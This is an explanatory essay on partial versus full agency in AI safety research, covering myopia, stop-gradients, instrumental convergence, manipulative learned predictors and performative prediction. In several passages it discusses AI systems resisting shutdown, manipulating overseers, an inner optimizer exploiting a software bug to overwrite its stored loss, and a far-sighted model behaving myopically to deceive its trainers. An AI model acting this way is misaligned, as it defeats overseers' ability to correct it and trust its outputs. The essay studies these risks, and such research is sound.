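# Partial agency and full agency: what the distinction means, and whether instrumental convergence leads from one to the other

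## What partial and full agency mean, and why convergence was expected

Partial agency and full agency are informal terms from AI safety research for how much of its influence on the world a system uses to pursue a goal. For example, two people might believe that a room is at 21 degrees and then see that the thermometer reads 17. The first changes the belief to 17. The second turns on the heater and waits for the belief to come true. Both end up with a belief that agrees with the thermometer, so a score based only on that agreement would be the same for both, even though only the first person based the belief on the room's temperature.

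A route by which a system's choice can affect the quantity that it values, or the quantity that fixes its score, is a channel of influence. Accuracy has two of them here, since the belief can move toward the room and the room can move toward the belief. A full agent takes account of every channel of influence on what it values. A partial agent optimizes through some channels and ignores others that would also pay. If accuracy is the measure, the person who corrects the belief is the partial agent, so "partial" need not mean defective. (Someone who turns on the heater to get warm is a different case, because the quantity there is comfort.)

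Suppose a system chooses x, and its payoff f(x, y(x)) depends on both x and another quantity, y, that x affects. A full agent picks the x that maximizes f(x, y(x)), accounting for how y will change. A partial agent treats y as fixed at its present value and picks the best x given that value. The total effect of a small change in x on the payoff is ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂y)(dy/dx), and the partial agent responds only to the first term.

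Suppose a stallholder brings x crates of apples to market, and a rival sees this and brings y crates. Each crate sells for 12 − x − y coins, so the stallholder earns x(12 − x − y), and the rival's best reply is y = (12 − x)/2. If the stallholder allows for that reply, he brings 6 crates, the rival brings 3, and the stallholder earns 18 coins. Now suppose he instead treats the rival's crates as fixed each morning and brings the number that earns him the most against them. Even if he starts at 6, his best choice against the rival's 3 crates is 4.5. The rival then brings 3.75, the stallholder drops to 4.125, and they soon settle at 4 crates each. The stallholder now earns 16 coins, less than he did at the start, even though each morning he made the best choice against the rival's crates as they stood.

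### Three names for one idea

The term comes from Abram Demski's essay *Partial Agency* (September 2019). Demski, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety theory, had noticed that he and two other researchers were using three different words for what seemed to be the same thing.

Evan Hubinger used the word "myopia". A myopic agent, in his sense, tries to give the best answer to the one question in front of it and does not consider what the answer may lead to later. He had written about the idea in *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (evhub, 2019), which concerns AI systems that accept correction.

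Scott Garrabrant spoke of "stop-gradients". Neural networks learn by gradient descent, in which a program repeatedly computes which way to nudge each of the network's numbers to improve the score, then nudges them all. A stop-gradient tells the program to treat some quantity as fixed in that computation, so that the network learns nothing from the effect of changing it. The second stallholder has, in effect, a stop-gradient on y. Demski's own example was the Nash equilibrium of game theory, in which each player's strategy is the best one if the others' strategies are held fixed. In symbols, a* = argmax f(a, a*), where the maximum is over a. The first argument of f represents the direct effects of the player's actions, and the second represents the other players knowing the strategy and responding to it. The player optimizes over the first and treats the second as fixed.

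Demski took the word "directionality" from the case of the thermometer. When belief and reality disagree, people who care about truth change the belief, so optimizing for truth works in only one direction. He first presented the three words as views of a single phenomenon. In the replies to the essay, he accepted that they don't always apply together, since a system could care only about the present answer and still raise its score by tampering with the record of the right answer. The essay became the first of six posts in the sequence *Partial Agency* (2019), in which he set out to "disassemble my concept of agency".

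Demski sorted several familiar contrasts under the two headings. An agent that cares only about the near future is partial and one with foresight is fuller, because the first gives up later gains that its present choices could secure. A system that only fits its beliefs to the world is partial compared with one that would also fit the world to its beliefs. With values, an agent is partial if it changes the world to suit its preferences but leaves the preferences alone, because it passes up the easier option of coming to prefer whatever it already has. An agent that respects its off switch, or refrains from manipulating the people in charge of it, is partial compared with one that resists shutdown or manipulates them. Demski also placed theories of rational choice on this scale, with causal decision theory nearer the partial end than evidential decision theory, which counts more kinds of connection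 between an act and an outcome as influence.

Under this classification, researchers remove barriers to full agency when they try to get agents to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and add barriers when they try to get an agent to leave its off switch alone.

### Why convergence seemed to lead to full agency

Demski had long leaned toward removing the barriers, partly because he expected full agency to win in the long run anyway. He based that expectation on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as survival and resources.

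Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) is an early and influential statement of instrumental convergence. It describes "drives", meaning tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "unless explicitly counteracted". His standard example is a robot with the goal of playing good chess. The robot has a reason to stay on, because it can't play chess once someone turns it off. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces the argument to roughly this point. The same reasoning gives the robot reasons to acquire more computers and energy, and to keep anyone from rewriting its goal.

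In a March 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro predicted that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system would "converge on a particular architecture", that of the rational agent in economics, which maximizes expected utility (the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability). His reason was that departures from this architecture can be exploited. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, and other people can make money from this. Competitors look for such weaknesses, so markets and natural selection tend to remove them, but only the ones that some competitor is exploiting at the time. A machine that examines and rewrites its own design would look for every possible weakness and remove it unless that took too many resources. Neglecting a channel of influence looks like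 another such weakness, so by this argument the machine would correct it and move closer to full agency.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more cautious argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He proposed that certain instrumental values would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, the protection of final goals against change, cognitive enhancement, better technology and the acquisition of resources. His argument for self-preservation assumes a final goal that extends some way into the future. He also denied that the danger of exploitation gives an agent a strong general reason to remove every incoherence in its beliefs. An agent that never meets a clever bookmaker, or never bets, loses little by having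 a few incoherent beliefs and avoids the effort of repairing them. His example of a creature with little use for more intelligence is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain.

Bostrom's thesis suggests that agents will tend to pursue particular subgoals, and to improve their reasoning where that helps them achieve their goals. It does not imply that all agents end up with the same design. Expecting full agency as the end point requires something closer to Omohundro's version.

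Demski used to think that "full agency should result from instrumental convergence", so an engineer who built an agent to ignore some channel would be working against immense pressure and would probably fail. Demski therefore concluded that AI safety researchers should try to understand full agency much better and look for ways to give full agents good goals, and should not count on averting danger by keeping agents partial.

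The argument that instrumental convergence leads from partial to full agency has a gap, because it applies only to agents that are ignoring something they would want. Suppose an agent values the total amount of some quantity but ignores a channel through which it could get more. Using the channel would serve its goal, so once the agent can see this, it has a reason to start. But a system that values only the very next reward has no use for later ones, so convergence gives it no reason to pursue them. Such a system fails Bostrom's condition that an agent's goals reach into the future. Demski's term "partial agent" covers both cases.

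### The puzzle

Demski had different reasons for doubting that full agency should be treated as the default. First, partial agency is sometimes exactly what people want, as with a predictor that adjusts its beliefs to match the world, and in such cases it does not look like a crude restriction on something better. Second, it seems to be a component of full agency, because an agent needs an accurate picture of the world to steer it, and the part that forms this picture should not make it more accurate by changing the world. Third, partial agency is everywhere in nature.

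Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected to the second point in the replies to *Partial Agency*. He wrote that nobody wants to close the gap between beliefs and reality for its own sake, only as a means to other ends. He expected the distinction between means and ends to explain the case better than the distinction between partial and full agency. Demski agreed that accuracy is a means but thought this left the interesting part unexplained. Even when accuracy is a subgoal, it is pursued in only one direction, by changing beliefs to fit reality, and people who design learning algorithms build it in as if it were the final goal. But he conceded that a perfectly full agent might need no partial components at all, and that it may be safer to say that fuller agents often want to use more partial processes for some of their work.

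The observations led him to what he called the partial agency paradox. A selection process, such as gradient descent, evolution or a market, keeps or strengthens what scores well. It is easy to see how such a process drives things toward the maximum of some function, but much harder to see how it could do so through some channels and not others. If a process rewards success through one channel and doesn't detect a second, it can't penalize use of the second, so a newcomer that exploits both should eventually outdo those that exploit only one. Yet short-sighted agents are common, and so is a notion of truth in which beliefs are adjusted to fit the world.

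His tentative answer was that selection processes favour partial agency by default, without anyone having to balance a full optimizer's incentives until it becomes indifferent to some channel. Learning requires a system to do roughly the same thing repeatedly and get feedback, which divides its experience into episodes. An episode is a stretch of experience whose rewards are assumed to depend only on actions within it, so a strategy gets no credit for benefits that fall outside the episode. The boundary between episodes can be soft. If the environment always returns to the same state, the learner can try again after any mistake, and if the learner discounts the future, events far enough ahead count for so little that they effectively belong to another episode.

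Demski allowed that some learning schemes might approach full agency in the limit, for instance as discounting approaches zero, or with agents that can bind themselves in advance. He said only that he knew of no learning setup that rewards developing full agency, whereas setups that reward partial agency are easy to find.

The answer also gives little information about what happens inside a trained system. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) had analyzed the possibility that training produces a model that is itself an optimizer. Such an inner optimizer searches for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the training objective. Demski pointed out that an inner optimizer could give short-sighted answers throughout training and still have long-range values.

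He opened the essay by describing its contents as very rough intuitions, and near the end he called the concept "probably confused". He doubted two of his own examples. He thought it made little sense to call an agent partial because it declines to tamper with its own reward signal, and that a short horizon might be just a preference about time. If those examples are excluded, the rest may be several phenomena that share a name, and we can only tell how much they have in common by looking at each case.

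Full agency is even harder to define. Without discounting, the total that a far-sighted agent is supposed to maximize may not be well defined. Shah offered a thought experiment, which Demski largely accepted, in which an algorithm outside the universe simulates all of history with the agent in it, adds up how well things went, adjusts the agent, and runs history again until no adjustment helps. The resulting agent would ignore nothing. It would plan over all of time and exploit the fact that others can predict it. But no real learner is in the algorithm's position. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game from outside and can hold the entire game in his head, with Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to change and so must be smaller than it. Shah concluded that any learning process inside the world misses something the outside algorithm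 would catch, and that partial agency is the result.

### Selection and control

Unlike Shah's algorithm, most agents cannot replay history. Demski had already built a distinction on that difference in *Selection vs Control* (2019), which he later named as background to the sequence. A selection process in this narrower sense can try out candidates, score each one, and compare them. His example is simulated annealing, a search method that constructs and scores many possible solutions before it outputs one. Bad candidates along the way do no harm, and looking at one candidate does not change the value of the next. A control process gets only one run. A heat-seeking missile, for example, uses its sensors to steer along a single path, and each correction changes which corrections are still possible. To judge how well it did, an observer has to imagine the paths it did not take.

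Selection and control often occur together, one as part of the other. A chess program can't take moves back during a game, which makes its play control, but it chooses each move by searching through thousands of possible continuations, which is selection. Engineers may also use a search to design a controller, as when they train a network to steer a robot inside a physics simulation. Demski admitted that the boundary is blurry. A gambler looking for the best of several slot machines can try any of them at any time, as in selection, but every pull costs real money, as in control. He ended unsure whether selection and control are two types of thing or only two ways to analyze the same thing.

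When a commenter on *Partial Agency* suggested that evolutionary algorithms could train agents in simulated environments, Demski replied that this assumes away the difficulty. A designer who can simulate the whole environment can get full agency by optimizing it from outside, as Shah's algorithm does. The paradox concerns a learner partway through its only run, with no resets, that has to work out what it should have done from a single stream of feedback.

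### Two questions

Asking whether instrumental convergence leads to full agency combines two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether training, or any other selection process, produces partial agents. The second is whether partial agents that can reason about their own situation turn themselves into full ones. Omohundro's argument already contained both, since it covered markets and evolution, which shape an agent from outside, as well as a machine that modifies itself.

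Hubinger doubted part of Demski's answer to the first. He replied that an agent close to full agency might behave short-sightedly in training, either because its goal discounts the future or because it is deceiving its trainers, and that training would then keep it. He also thought full agency might be simpler for a learning process to find, since ignoring a channel is mathematically odd. Demski accepted the point about simplicity but distinguished what a process finds early from what it settles on. He argued that if strategic manipulation puts a model at a disadvantage at every step, models that manipulate may be common at first but should eventually be outcompeted.

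Shah's doubt was about the second question. A model that can reason can follow the same argument Shah did, and if it is trying to maximize some simple function of the whole history of the universe, it should then move toward full agency by itself. That condition matters a lot, because such a goal already spans every channel. Demski claimed only that a selection process can favour partial agency as long as the rules of the game stay intact, and he acknowledged that a very intelligent organism can change those rules, as humans did to evolution.

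## A learned predictor that could influence its own training data

Demski's main example of training that favours partial agency is supervised learning, in which a program adjusts a neural network to bring its answers to questions closer to the known correct ones. Usually the network can't affect the questions. But suppose a bus company uses a network to forecast how many passengers will board each day, and plans the next day's service from the forecast. If Monday's forecast is slightly too high, the company sends a bigger bus on Tuesday, everyone at the stop can board, and Tuesday's count is easier to predict. The network can then reduce its total error either by forecasting each day as well as possible or by making one day's forecast a little worse so that the next day's is much better.

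Suppose the high forecast raises Monday's loss (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce) by 0.1 and lowers Tuesday's by 0.5. A full agent minimizing total loss would make the high forecast, because it lowers the total by 0.4. *Partial Agency* argues that gradient descent will train the network not to make that forecast.

### Where the credit goes

Let m be the strength of the parameters that push Monday's forecast up, with m = 1 for the full push. If the effects are proportional to m, Monday's loss is a + 0.1m and Tuesday's is b − 0.5m, where a and b are the losses without any push. Each unit of m lowers the total loss by 0.4, so an algorithm that minimized the total loss would increase m.

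Ordinary training takes each question and its right answer as given and computes how the parameters should change to improve the forecast. On Monday this gives +0.1 for m, so training reduces m. On Tuesday the parameters that pushed up Monday's forecast play no part in the new forecast, so the calculation gives 0. The sum is +0.1 instead of −0.4. The missing −0.5 comes from the effect on the bus company's planning, which is outside the calculation, so the procedure has a stop-gradient there even though nobody added one.

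Training does respond to Tuesday's low loss, but it strengthens the parameters that made a good forecast from an easy question. Demski allowed that training could strengthen the manipulation by accident if the parameters that pushed up Monday's forecast also did well on Tuesday. He thought this was fragile, because other parts of the network could forecast an easy Tuesday equally well. If ten parts shared the credit equally, for example, the manipulating part would get 0.05 of credit after adding 0.1 to Monday's loss. Parts that forecast Monday honestly would do better on Monday and grow stronger. Gradients don't actually divide into equal shares, and one of the questions at the end of Demski's essay is whether anyone can formalize the argument.

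### The free-rider

The argument is easier to make exact for a Bayesian learner, which holds many hypotheses and forecasts with a weighted average of their predictions. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of that observation under that hypothesis. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of this probability, measured in nats. If one hypothesis's loss is 0.1 nats higher than another's in some round, its weight relative to the other's shrinks by a factor of e^0.1, or about 1.1.

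Suppose a hypothesis M makes slightly wrong forecasts that leave the next question easier, and loses 0.1 nats a round by doing so. A second hypothesis, F, answers the easier questions just as well but never makes the slightly wrong forecasts. M starts with odds of 99 to 1, so the learner's forecasts are nearly M's and the manipulation works. Each easier question helps both hypotheses equally, whether by 0.5 nats or 5, so the benefit cancels when the learner compares them. Only M's loss of 0.1 nats a round affects the comparison, and after n rounds the odds in favour of M are 99 × e^(−0.1n).

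The odds are even after about 46 rounds. After 50, they have shifted by a factor of e^5, or about 148, and F leads by roughly 1.5 to 1. After 100, F leads by more than 200 to 1. As M loses weight, the learner's forecasts move away from M's and eventually stop affecting the next question. The easy questions then disappear for F too, and the learner's loss is higher than it was when M had most of the weight.

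The numbers are illustrative, but the mechanism is the one Demski described. He called hypotheses like F parasites, and compared the outcome to a game in which everyone would gain if someone made a sacrifice, but nobody does. He considered whether partial agents might therefore be groups of full agents holding each other back. He found this "a little true" but unhelpful, because it treats full agency as basic and builds partial agency from it.

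The calculation assumes that the learner has a hypothesis like F available and that M's manipulation helps F as much as it helps M. If M could bring about events that only M predicts, F would get none of the benefit. M would gain 0.5 nats a round and lose 0.1, so Bayesian learning would favour M.

### The dispute over independence

Rohin Shah's first explanation of partial agency was that learning algorithms treat their data points as independent draws from one fixed source. If the bus company's data were like that, Monday's answer could not influence Tuesday's question, so an algorithm that assumes this independence does not train the network to use the influence it has. Shah extended the explanation to reinforcement learning, where each data point is an episode and the algorithm misses effects on later episodes. He also applied it to games. If each data point is one match, the algorithm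 treats an opponent who adapts between matches as unchanging.

Demski accepted this at first but later decided that independence was "a red herring". His counterexample was Solomonoff induction, an idealized Bayesian learner that considers every computable hypothesis about the whole sequence of data and gives simpler ones more weight at the start. It does not assume independence, and one of its hypotheses can describe exactly how Monday's forecast affects Tuesday's passengers. But it updates its weights in the same way as the learner with M and F, so a free-rider still overtakes a manipulator. Each update to M's weight depends only on how well M predicted, not on how much M controlled the forecast that the company acted on, so M gets no credit for making the next question easier.

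The learner therefore lacks a form of credit assignment, which means working out which parts of a strategy caused the feedback. Reinforcement learning has to keep track of which action the system took, which lets it credit an early action for a later reward. A Bayesian predictor does not keep this record. F may contain a perfect model of how forecasts affect passengers, but knowing about this channel is not enough to make the learner exploit it.

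Shah replied that he had offered independence only as an especially clean example and a frequent cause. Solomonoff induction is not a counterexample to his broader claim that every learner inside the world misses something, but Demski's example refutes the narrower explanation based on independence. Dropping the assumption of independence need not make a predictor manipulative, but changing how training assigns credit might, so engineers should watch for that change.

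### When an outer loop brings the channel back

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran experiments on that kind of change in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. Their example is a news recommender that engineers score on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by learning to predict better or by changing its audience until their clicks are easy to predict. They call an incentive "hidden" from a learner if the behaviour would improve the score but the learner would not pick it up more often than by chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues presented an earlier version, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, at a workshop in 2019, the year of Demski's essay.

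The first of their two small tests is similar to the bus example. At each step, a learner predicts two random numbers, both with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best prediction for the current step is therefore zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds slightly more than 0.25 to the expected loss now and removes the first number's variance from the loss at the next step. If that variance is more than 0.25, this can reduce the total loss over the two steps.

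In the second test, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. If it cooperated last time, it now gets ½ for defecting and 0 for cooperating. If it defected last time, it gets −½ for defecting and −1 for cooperating. Cooperating therefore always lowers the current reward by ½ and raises the next one by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −½. The experimenters set the learner to count only the immediate reward, which makes defection the correct behaviour. The learner failed the test if it cooperated more often than it defected.

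Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, compares their scores at regular intervals, and replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It also makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment is. The inner training, the loss and the rewards stayed the same. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often did worse at the present step to do better at the next.

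Demski's argument suggests why. Each learner had its own copy of the environment, so a learner that did worse on one step to make the next easier was usually still there to benefit. The outer loop then copied all of that learner's parameters, including those that had made it do worse on the earlier step. Rivals in other copies of the environment could not free-ride on the easier step.

But the learners also cooperated when the outer loop compared them after every step, which a longer view of the rewards can't explain. Krueger and colleagues proposed that a correlation between a learner's successive moves also affected which learners the loop kept. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a step earlier, so it is probably benefiting from its own past move. A learner that defects gets ½ for one step, but if it defects again it gets −½, which is less than the cooperators' 0, and the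 outer loop is then likely to replace it.

They tested the two explanations separately. First they used a different outer loop, which adjusted the parameters to increase the sum of rewards over the whole interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, as expected if it comes from valuing later rewards. To isolate the correlation, they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, which estimates the reward that follows each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. The learner ignored future rewards and acted at random a tenth of the time. Because it tended to repeat its last action, it mostly saw the rewards for cooperating when it had just cooperated, and the rewards for defecting when it had just defected. This made cooperation look about as good as defection, although in any given situation defection earned a reward ½ higher.

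Ten of 30 such learners came to cooperate most of the time, and the behaviour showed no sign of fading in longer runs of 50,000 steps. But learners always learned to defect unless the experimenters first gave them one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and set their previous move to "cooperate". The result is therefore good evidence that an algorithm can count only immediate rewards and still fail to behave myopically, but weak evidence about how often this happens.

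Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step. If a learner sacrifices current performance to improve the next step, the learner that arrives next can free-ride on the improvement. In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its level under ordinary training, and no Q-learner trained with it cooperated most of the time. It worked less well when there were only ten learners and the outer loop acted at every step, with cooperation still reaching as much as 20%.

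Context swapping failed in a third experiment, which simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each recommendation increased that type of user's interest in the article's topic and changed how likely such users were to return. In 20 trials, each with 20 learners, the outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner and also made the audience change faster. More accurate recommenders might change their users more anyway, so it is more informative to compare recommenders at equal accuracy. The audience changed less with the outer loop than with ordinary training when accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above 60%. Context swapping had no significant effect on this change. Krueger and colleagues thought it unsuited to the task because the audiences in different copies of the simulation grow apart, so a learner moved to a new copy may need a different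 strategy. They also called the simulation an extremely crude picture of reality, and had built it so that recommendations would always change the users.

These experiments date from 2020 and used very small learners, some with a single adjustable number. They support Demski's claim about plain gradient descent, but also show that the claim can fail for a larger procedure built around gradient descent. A company that trains several forecasting networks and keeps whichever did best in use has an outer loop, even if it doesn't consider that selection part of training. The experiments don't show how strong the effect would be in a large network, where a successful manipulation may be much harder to find than a prediction above 0.5.

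### Objections about the trained model

The argument so far concerns what training strengthens, but Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory and AI safety, raised a problem with the goals the finished model might have. Training could produce an inner optimizer whose goal is a low value in the memory location that stores the loss. Good answers to ordinary questions achieve this goal, so training would not select against it. But once the model understands its situation well enough, it could output a string of text that exploits a bug in the software reading its answers, take over the computer, and overwrite the stored loss.

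Such a model might have no goals beyond the current question. Dai's objection therefore applies to the idea that a predictor improves its score only by changing its answers, and it doesn't affect the bus argument.

Another commenter thought this outcome unlikely, expecting training to favour simple goals, which a goal about a location in memory is not. The commenter compared this to evolution, which gave animals goals that are simple to state in terms of what they sense, such as avoiding pain, rather than the goal of spreading their DNA, which would have required a complicated model of the world. Dai answered that, on varied enough data, a model with a simpler substitute goal would score worse than one whose goal was to minimise the stored loss, so enough further training should produce the second. Demski leaned toward the commenter's view but still wanted a theory that covered Dai's case.

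A third participant described how the goal could change without further training. A model that wants to answer accurately may eventually learn that the computer stores the correct answer at a certain place in memory. Because the stored value has always matched the correct answer in its experience, the model might begin to treat that value as the goal. This exchange does not establish which goals a network would acquire, and the bus argument does not rule out the problem Dai raised.

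Hubinger's point that full agency may be simpler to learn is easier to answer. He expected Solomonoff induction to find something much closer to full agency, but simplicity only improves a manipulator's initial odds. If a manipulator's shortest description is 10 bits shorter than the free-rider's, Solomonoff induction starts with odds of about 1,000 to 1 in the manipulator's favor. If the manipulator's log loss is then 0.1 nats higher each round, the odds are even after about 70 rounds. This is a version of Demski's reply that manipulators should eventually lose.

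This can take a long time, though. If manipulation increases the loss by only 0.001 nats a round, the same head start lasts about 7,000 rounds, and an engineer who stops training before then may keep the manipulator. Demski acknowledged that a complete account would have to cover what an algorithm does with realistic resources, but he concentrated on the limit because it is easier to analyze.

The reply doesn't work against Hubinger's other point, that an agent with far-reaching goals may behave myopically throughout training. If such an agent gives the same answers as an honest predictor, the two have the same loss on every question, and their relative odds never change, however many rounds of training there are. Demski conceded this. Carlsmith later examined the same possibility in his report *Scheming AIs*, where he asks whether a model's goals might extend beyond the period that training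 directly pressures it to care about. Low loss on the training questions is compatible with either kind of goal.

Instrumental convergence hardly applies to the plain predictor, because no part of it has low total loss as a goal. An inner optimizer could have that goal, which would give it a reason to make later questions easier. Demski recognized that his free-rider argument is also weaker in this case. The optimizer both plans the manipulation and exploits the result, so training credits a single structure for the whole strategy. Other parts of the network may have too little information about the plan to exploit it.

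## A forecaster whose forecast changes the event

In the bus example, Monday's forecast affected only Tuesday's question, so a forecaster that valued its score on one question at a time had no incentive to manipulate. But a forecast can change the event it describes. If a trusted newspaper announces that a bank will probably fail, customers withdraw their money and the bank becomes more likely to fail. A forecaster can use this influence to raise its score on the present question, so valuing only that score isn't enough to remove the incentive.

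Demski explored the problem in a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), about a company with a machine that can forecast anything. An intern worries that several different forecasts might each come true if the machine announced them, so it would have to choose between them. A mathematician replies that the learning algorithm only moves the machine's answers toward what has already happened. It doesn't choose a self-fulfilling forecast, and may never settle on one. An economist compares the parts of the machine to traders in a prediction market. Traders profit from knowing what others don't, so they might also profit from causing events that only they can foresee. Demski did not endorse any of the characters' views, and said he was very uncertain about all of it.

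Forecasts of this kind are now the subject of a field called performative prediction. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the name to the philosophy of language, where "I promise" is a performative utterance because saying it makes the promise.

### An honest forecast with the worst score

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if a forecaster who can't affect the event gets the highest expected score by reporting the probability it believes, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. The negative squared error is strictly proper. If the event has probability q and the forecast is p, the expected score is −(p − q)² − q(1 − q), where (p − q)² is the penalty for stating the wrong probability and q(1 − q) is the penalty for the event's uncertainty. A forecaster who can't affect the event can only reduce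 the first penalty, so it reports p = q.

Now let the event's probability q depend on the forecast p, so that q = f(p). A forecast is a fixed point if f(p) = p, meaning it is still correct after people have heard it and reacted.

Suppose f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. The only fixed point is 0.5, and its expected score is −0.25. If the forecaster announces 0 instead, the probability falls to 0.2. The forecast's error of 0.2 subtracts 0.04 from the expected score, but the event's uncertainty now subtracts only 0.16 instead of 0.25, so the total is −0.20. Announcing 1 raises the probability to 0.8 and also scores −0.20. The expected score for any p is −0.25 + 0.2(p − 0.5)², so the honest forecast of 0.5 has the lowest expected score.

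The scoring rule affects how extreme a forecast the forecaster announces. Under the logarithmic score, which is the Bayesian learner's loss with the sign reversed, the penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. A forecaster that exploits its influence would therefore announce about 0.84, where the true probability is about 0.70, or about 0.16, where it is about 0.30.

### How far the best-scoring forecast strays

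Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that every strictly proper scoring rule can reward misreporting when the forecast affects the event. For any such rule, and any honest forecast strictly between 0 and 1, they constructed a function f from the forecast to the event's probability for which that forecast is the only fixed point but some other forecast scores higher. This happens even though, in their construction, changing the forecast always changes the probability by a smaller amount.

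They also showed that such cases are typical. Suppose the scoring rule is twice differentiable and f is a random smooth function whose value and slope at any given forecast have a bounded joint density (roughly, no exact combination of the two has a positive probability). Then, with probability 1, no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both a fixed point and the best-scoring forecast.

Squared error shows why. If the best-scoring forecast p is strictly between 0 and 1, it satisfies p − f(p) = s(p − 0.5), where s is the slope of f at p. It is honest only if the slope is zero or the forecast is 0.5. For example, suppose the honest forecast is 0.7 and the slope is 0.3, so that f(p) = 0.49 + 0.3p. The best-scoring forecast is 0.85, which produces a probability of 0.745. The forecaster overstates the probability by 0.105 to raise its expected score from −0.210 to −0.201.

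For the general bound, let G(p) be the expected score of a correct forecast p, let g(p) be the gradient of G, and let γ be a positive lower limit on the curvature of G at p. If f, G and g are differentiable at the best-scoring forecast p, then Oesterheld and colleagues showed that

‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ ‖Df(p)‖ ‖g(p)‖ / γ,

where ‖Df(p)‖ measures how strongly the forecast moves the probabilities. With squared error and a yes-or-no event, this says that the error is at most s|p − 0.5|. If the slope never exceeds some s below 1, the forecast is also within s|p − 0.5|/(1 − s) of the fixed point. The forecast of 0.85 reaches both limits exactly.

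For yes-or-no events, a designer can in principle shrink the error by choosing a better scoring rule. For any limit on the slope of f, some proper rule keeps the error as small as the designer wants, but it has to penalize errors very unevenly. If the slope is at most 0.6 and the designer wants the error below about 0.7 percentage points, the rule that Oesterheld and colleagues used penalizes a small error near two-thirds roughly 1,200 times as heavily as the same error near one-half. They proved that any rule with this guarantee is similarly uneven, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With three possible outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for a given limit on the forecaster's influence.

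They also simulated 948 random worlds with five outcomes each, scoring forecasts by squared error. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.10 away from the probabilities it produced and 0.15 away from the fixed point. The worlds were linear and artificial, so these figures are evidence only that the errors need not be tiny.

### Training that holds the event fixed

A stop-gradient on f(p) changes the result. Suppose the company retrains the forecaster in the worked example after each round to match how often the event happened under the previous forecast. Starting from 0, the forecast moves to 0.2, 0.32 and 0.392, and approaches 0.5. Its expected score falls from −0.20 toward −0.25, because each retraining improves the score only for the old probability, which the new forecast then changes. The stallholder lost money in the same way when he treated his rival's crates as fixed.

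An appendix to *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* draws the connection to Demski's essay, citing it for the stop-gradient. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecast p is a fixed point exactly when it is the best reply to the probability f(p) that it produces. A fixed point is also a Nash equilibrium of a game in which one player chooses p to match q and another chooses q to match f(p). Ordinary gradient training on observed outcomes has this stop-gradient built in, as in the bus example.

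Such training doesn't always settle, as the mathematician in Demski's story warned. Full retraining reaches the fixed point from any starting forecast if the absolute value of f's slope never exceeds some constant less than 1. But suppose a forecast of a crowded beach keeps people away, with f(p) = 1 − p. A forecast of 0.2 then leads to 0.8, which leads back to 0.2, and so on. If the forecaster instead moves only a tenth of the way toward the observed frequency each time, the forecast goes from 0.2 to 0.26 to 0.308 and converges to 0.5.

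Oesterheld and colleagues proved that gradient training converges if it starts close enough to a fixed point, the steps are small enough, and the forecast's influence there is weak compared with the ratio of the score's smallest curvature to its largest. According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), the standard convergence results for performative prediction in general also require the data's sensitivity to the model to be small relative to the curvature of the loss. The beach example shows that such conditions can be stricter than necessary.

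If f jumps, it may have no fixed point. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. Forecasting 90% triggers the care and lowers the risk to 20%, while forecasting 20% leaves the risk at 90%, so both forecasts are wrong. Gradient training would keep moving the forecast back and forth across the threshold. A forecaster that maximized its score would predict exactly 70%, the closest it can get to 90% without triggering the care, and 90% of these patients would die.

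### Fixed points that do harm

Honesty doesn't guarantee a good result either. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If it publishes a probability p, the actual probability of a run is f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), so the forecast is correct only at the fixed points 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Repeated retraining that starts just below 0.6 ends at 0.1, and retraining that starts just above it ends at 0.9. Both final forecasts are correct, but at 0.9 the bank probably collapses, and the difference is due only to where training started.

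A score-maximizing forecaster would be worse for the bank because it would announce that a run is certain. That announcement makes the probability of a run 0.946 and gives an expected squared error of 0.054, the lowest possible, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of either 0.1 or 0.9. The score measures only predictability, so it gives no weight to the bank's survival.

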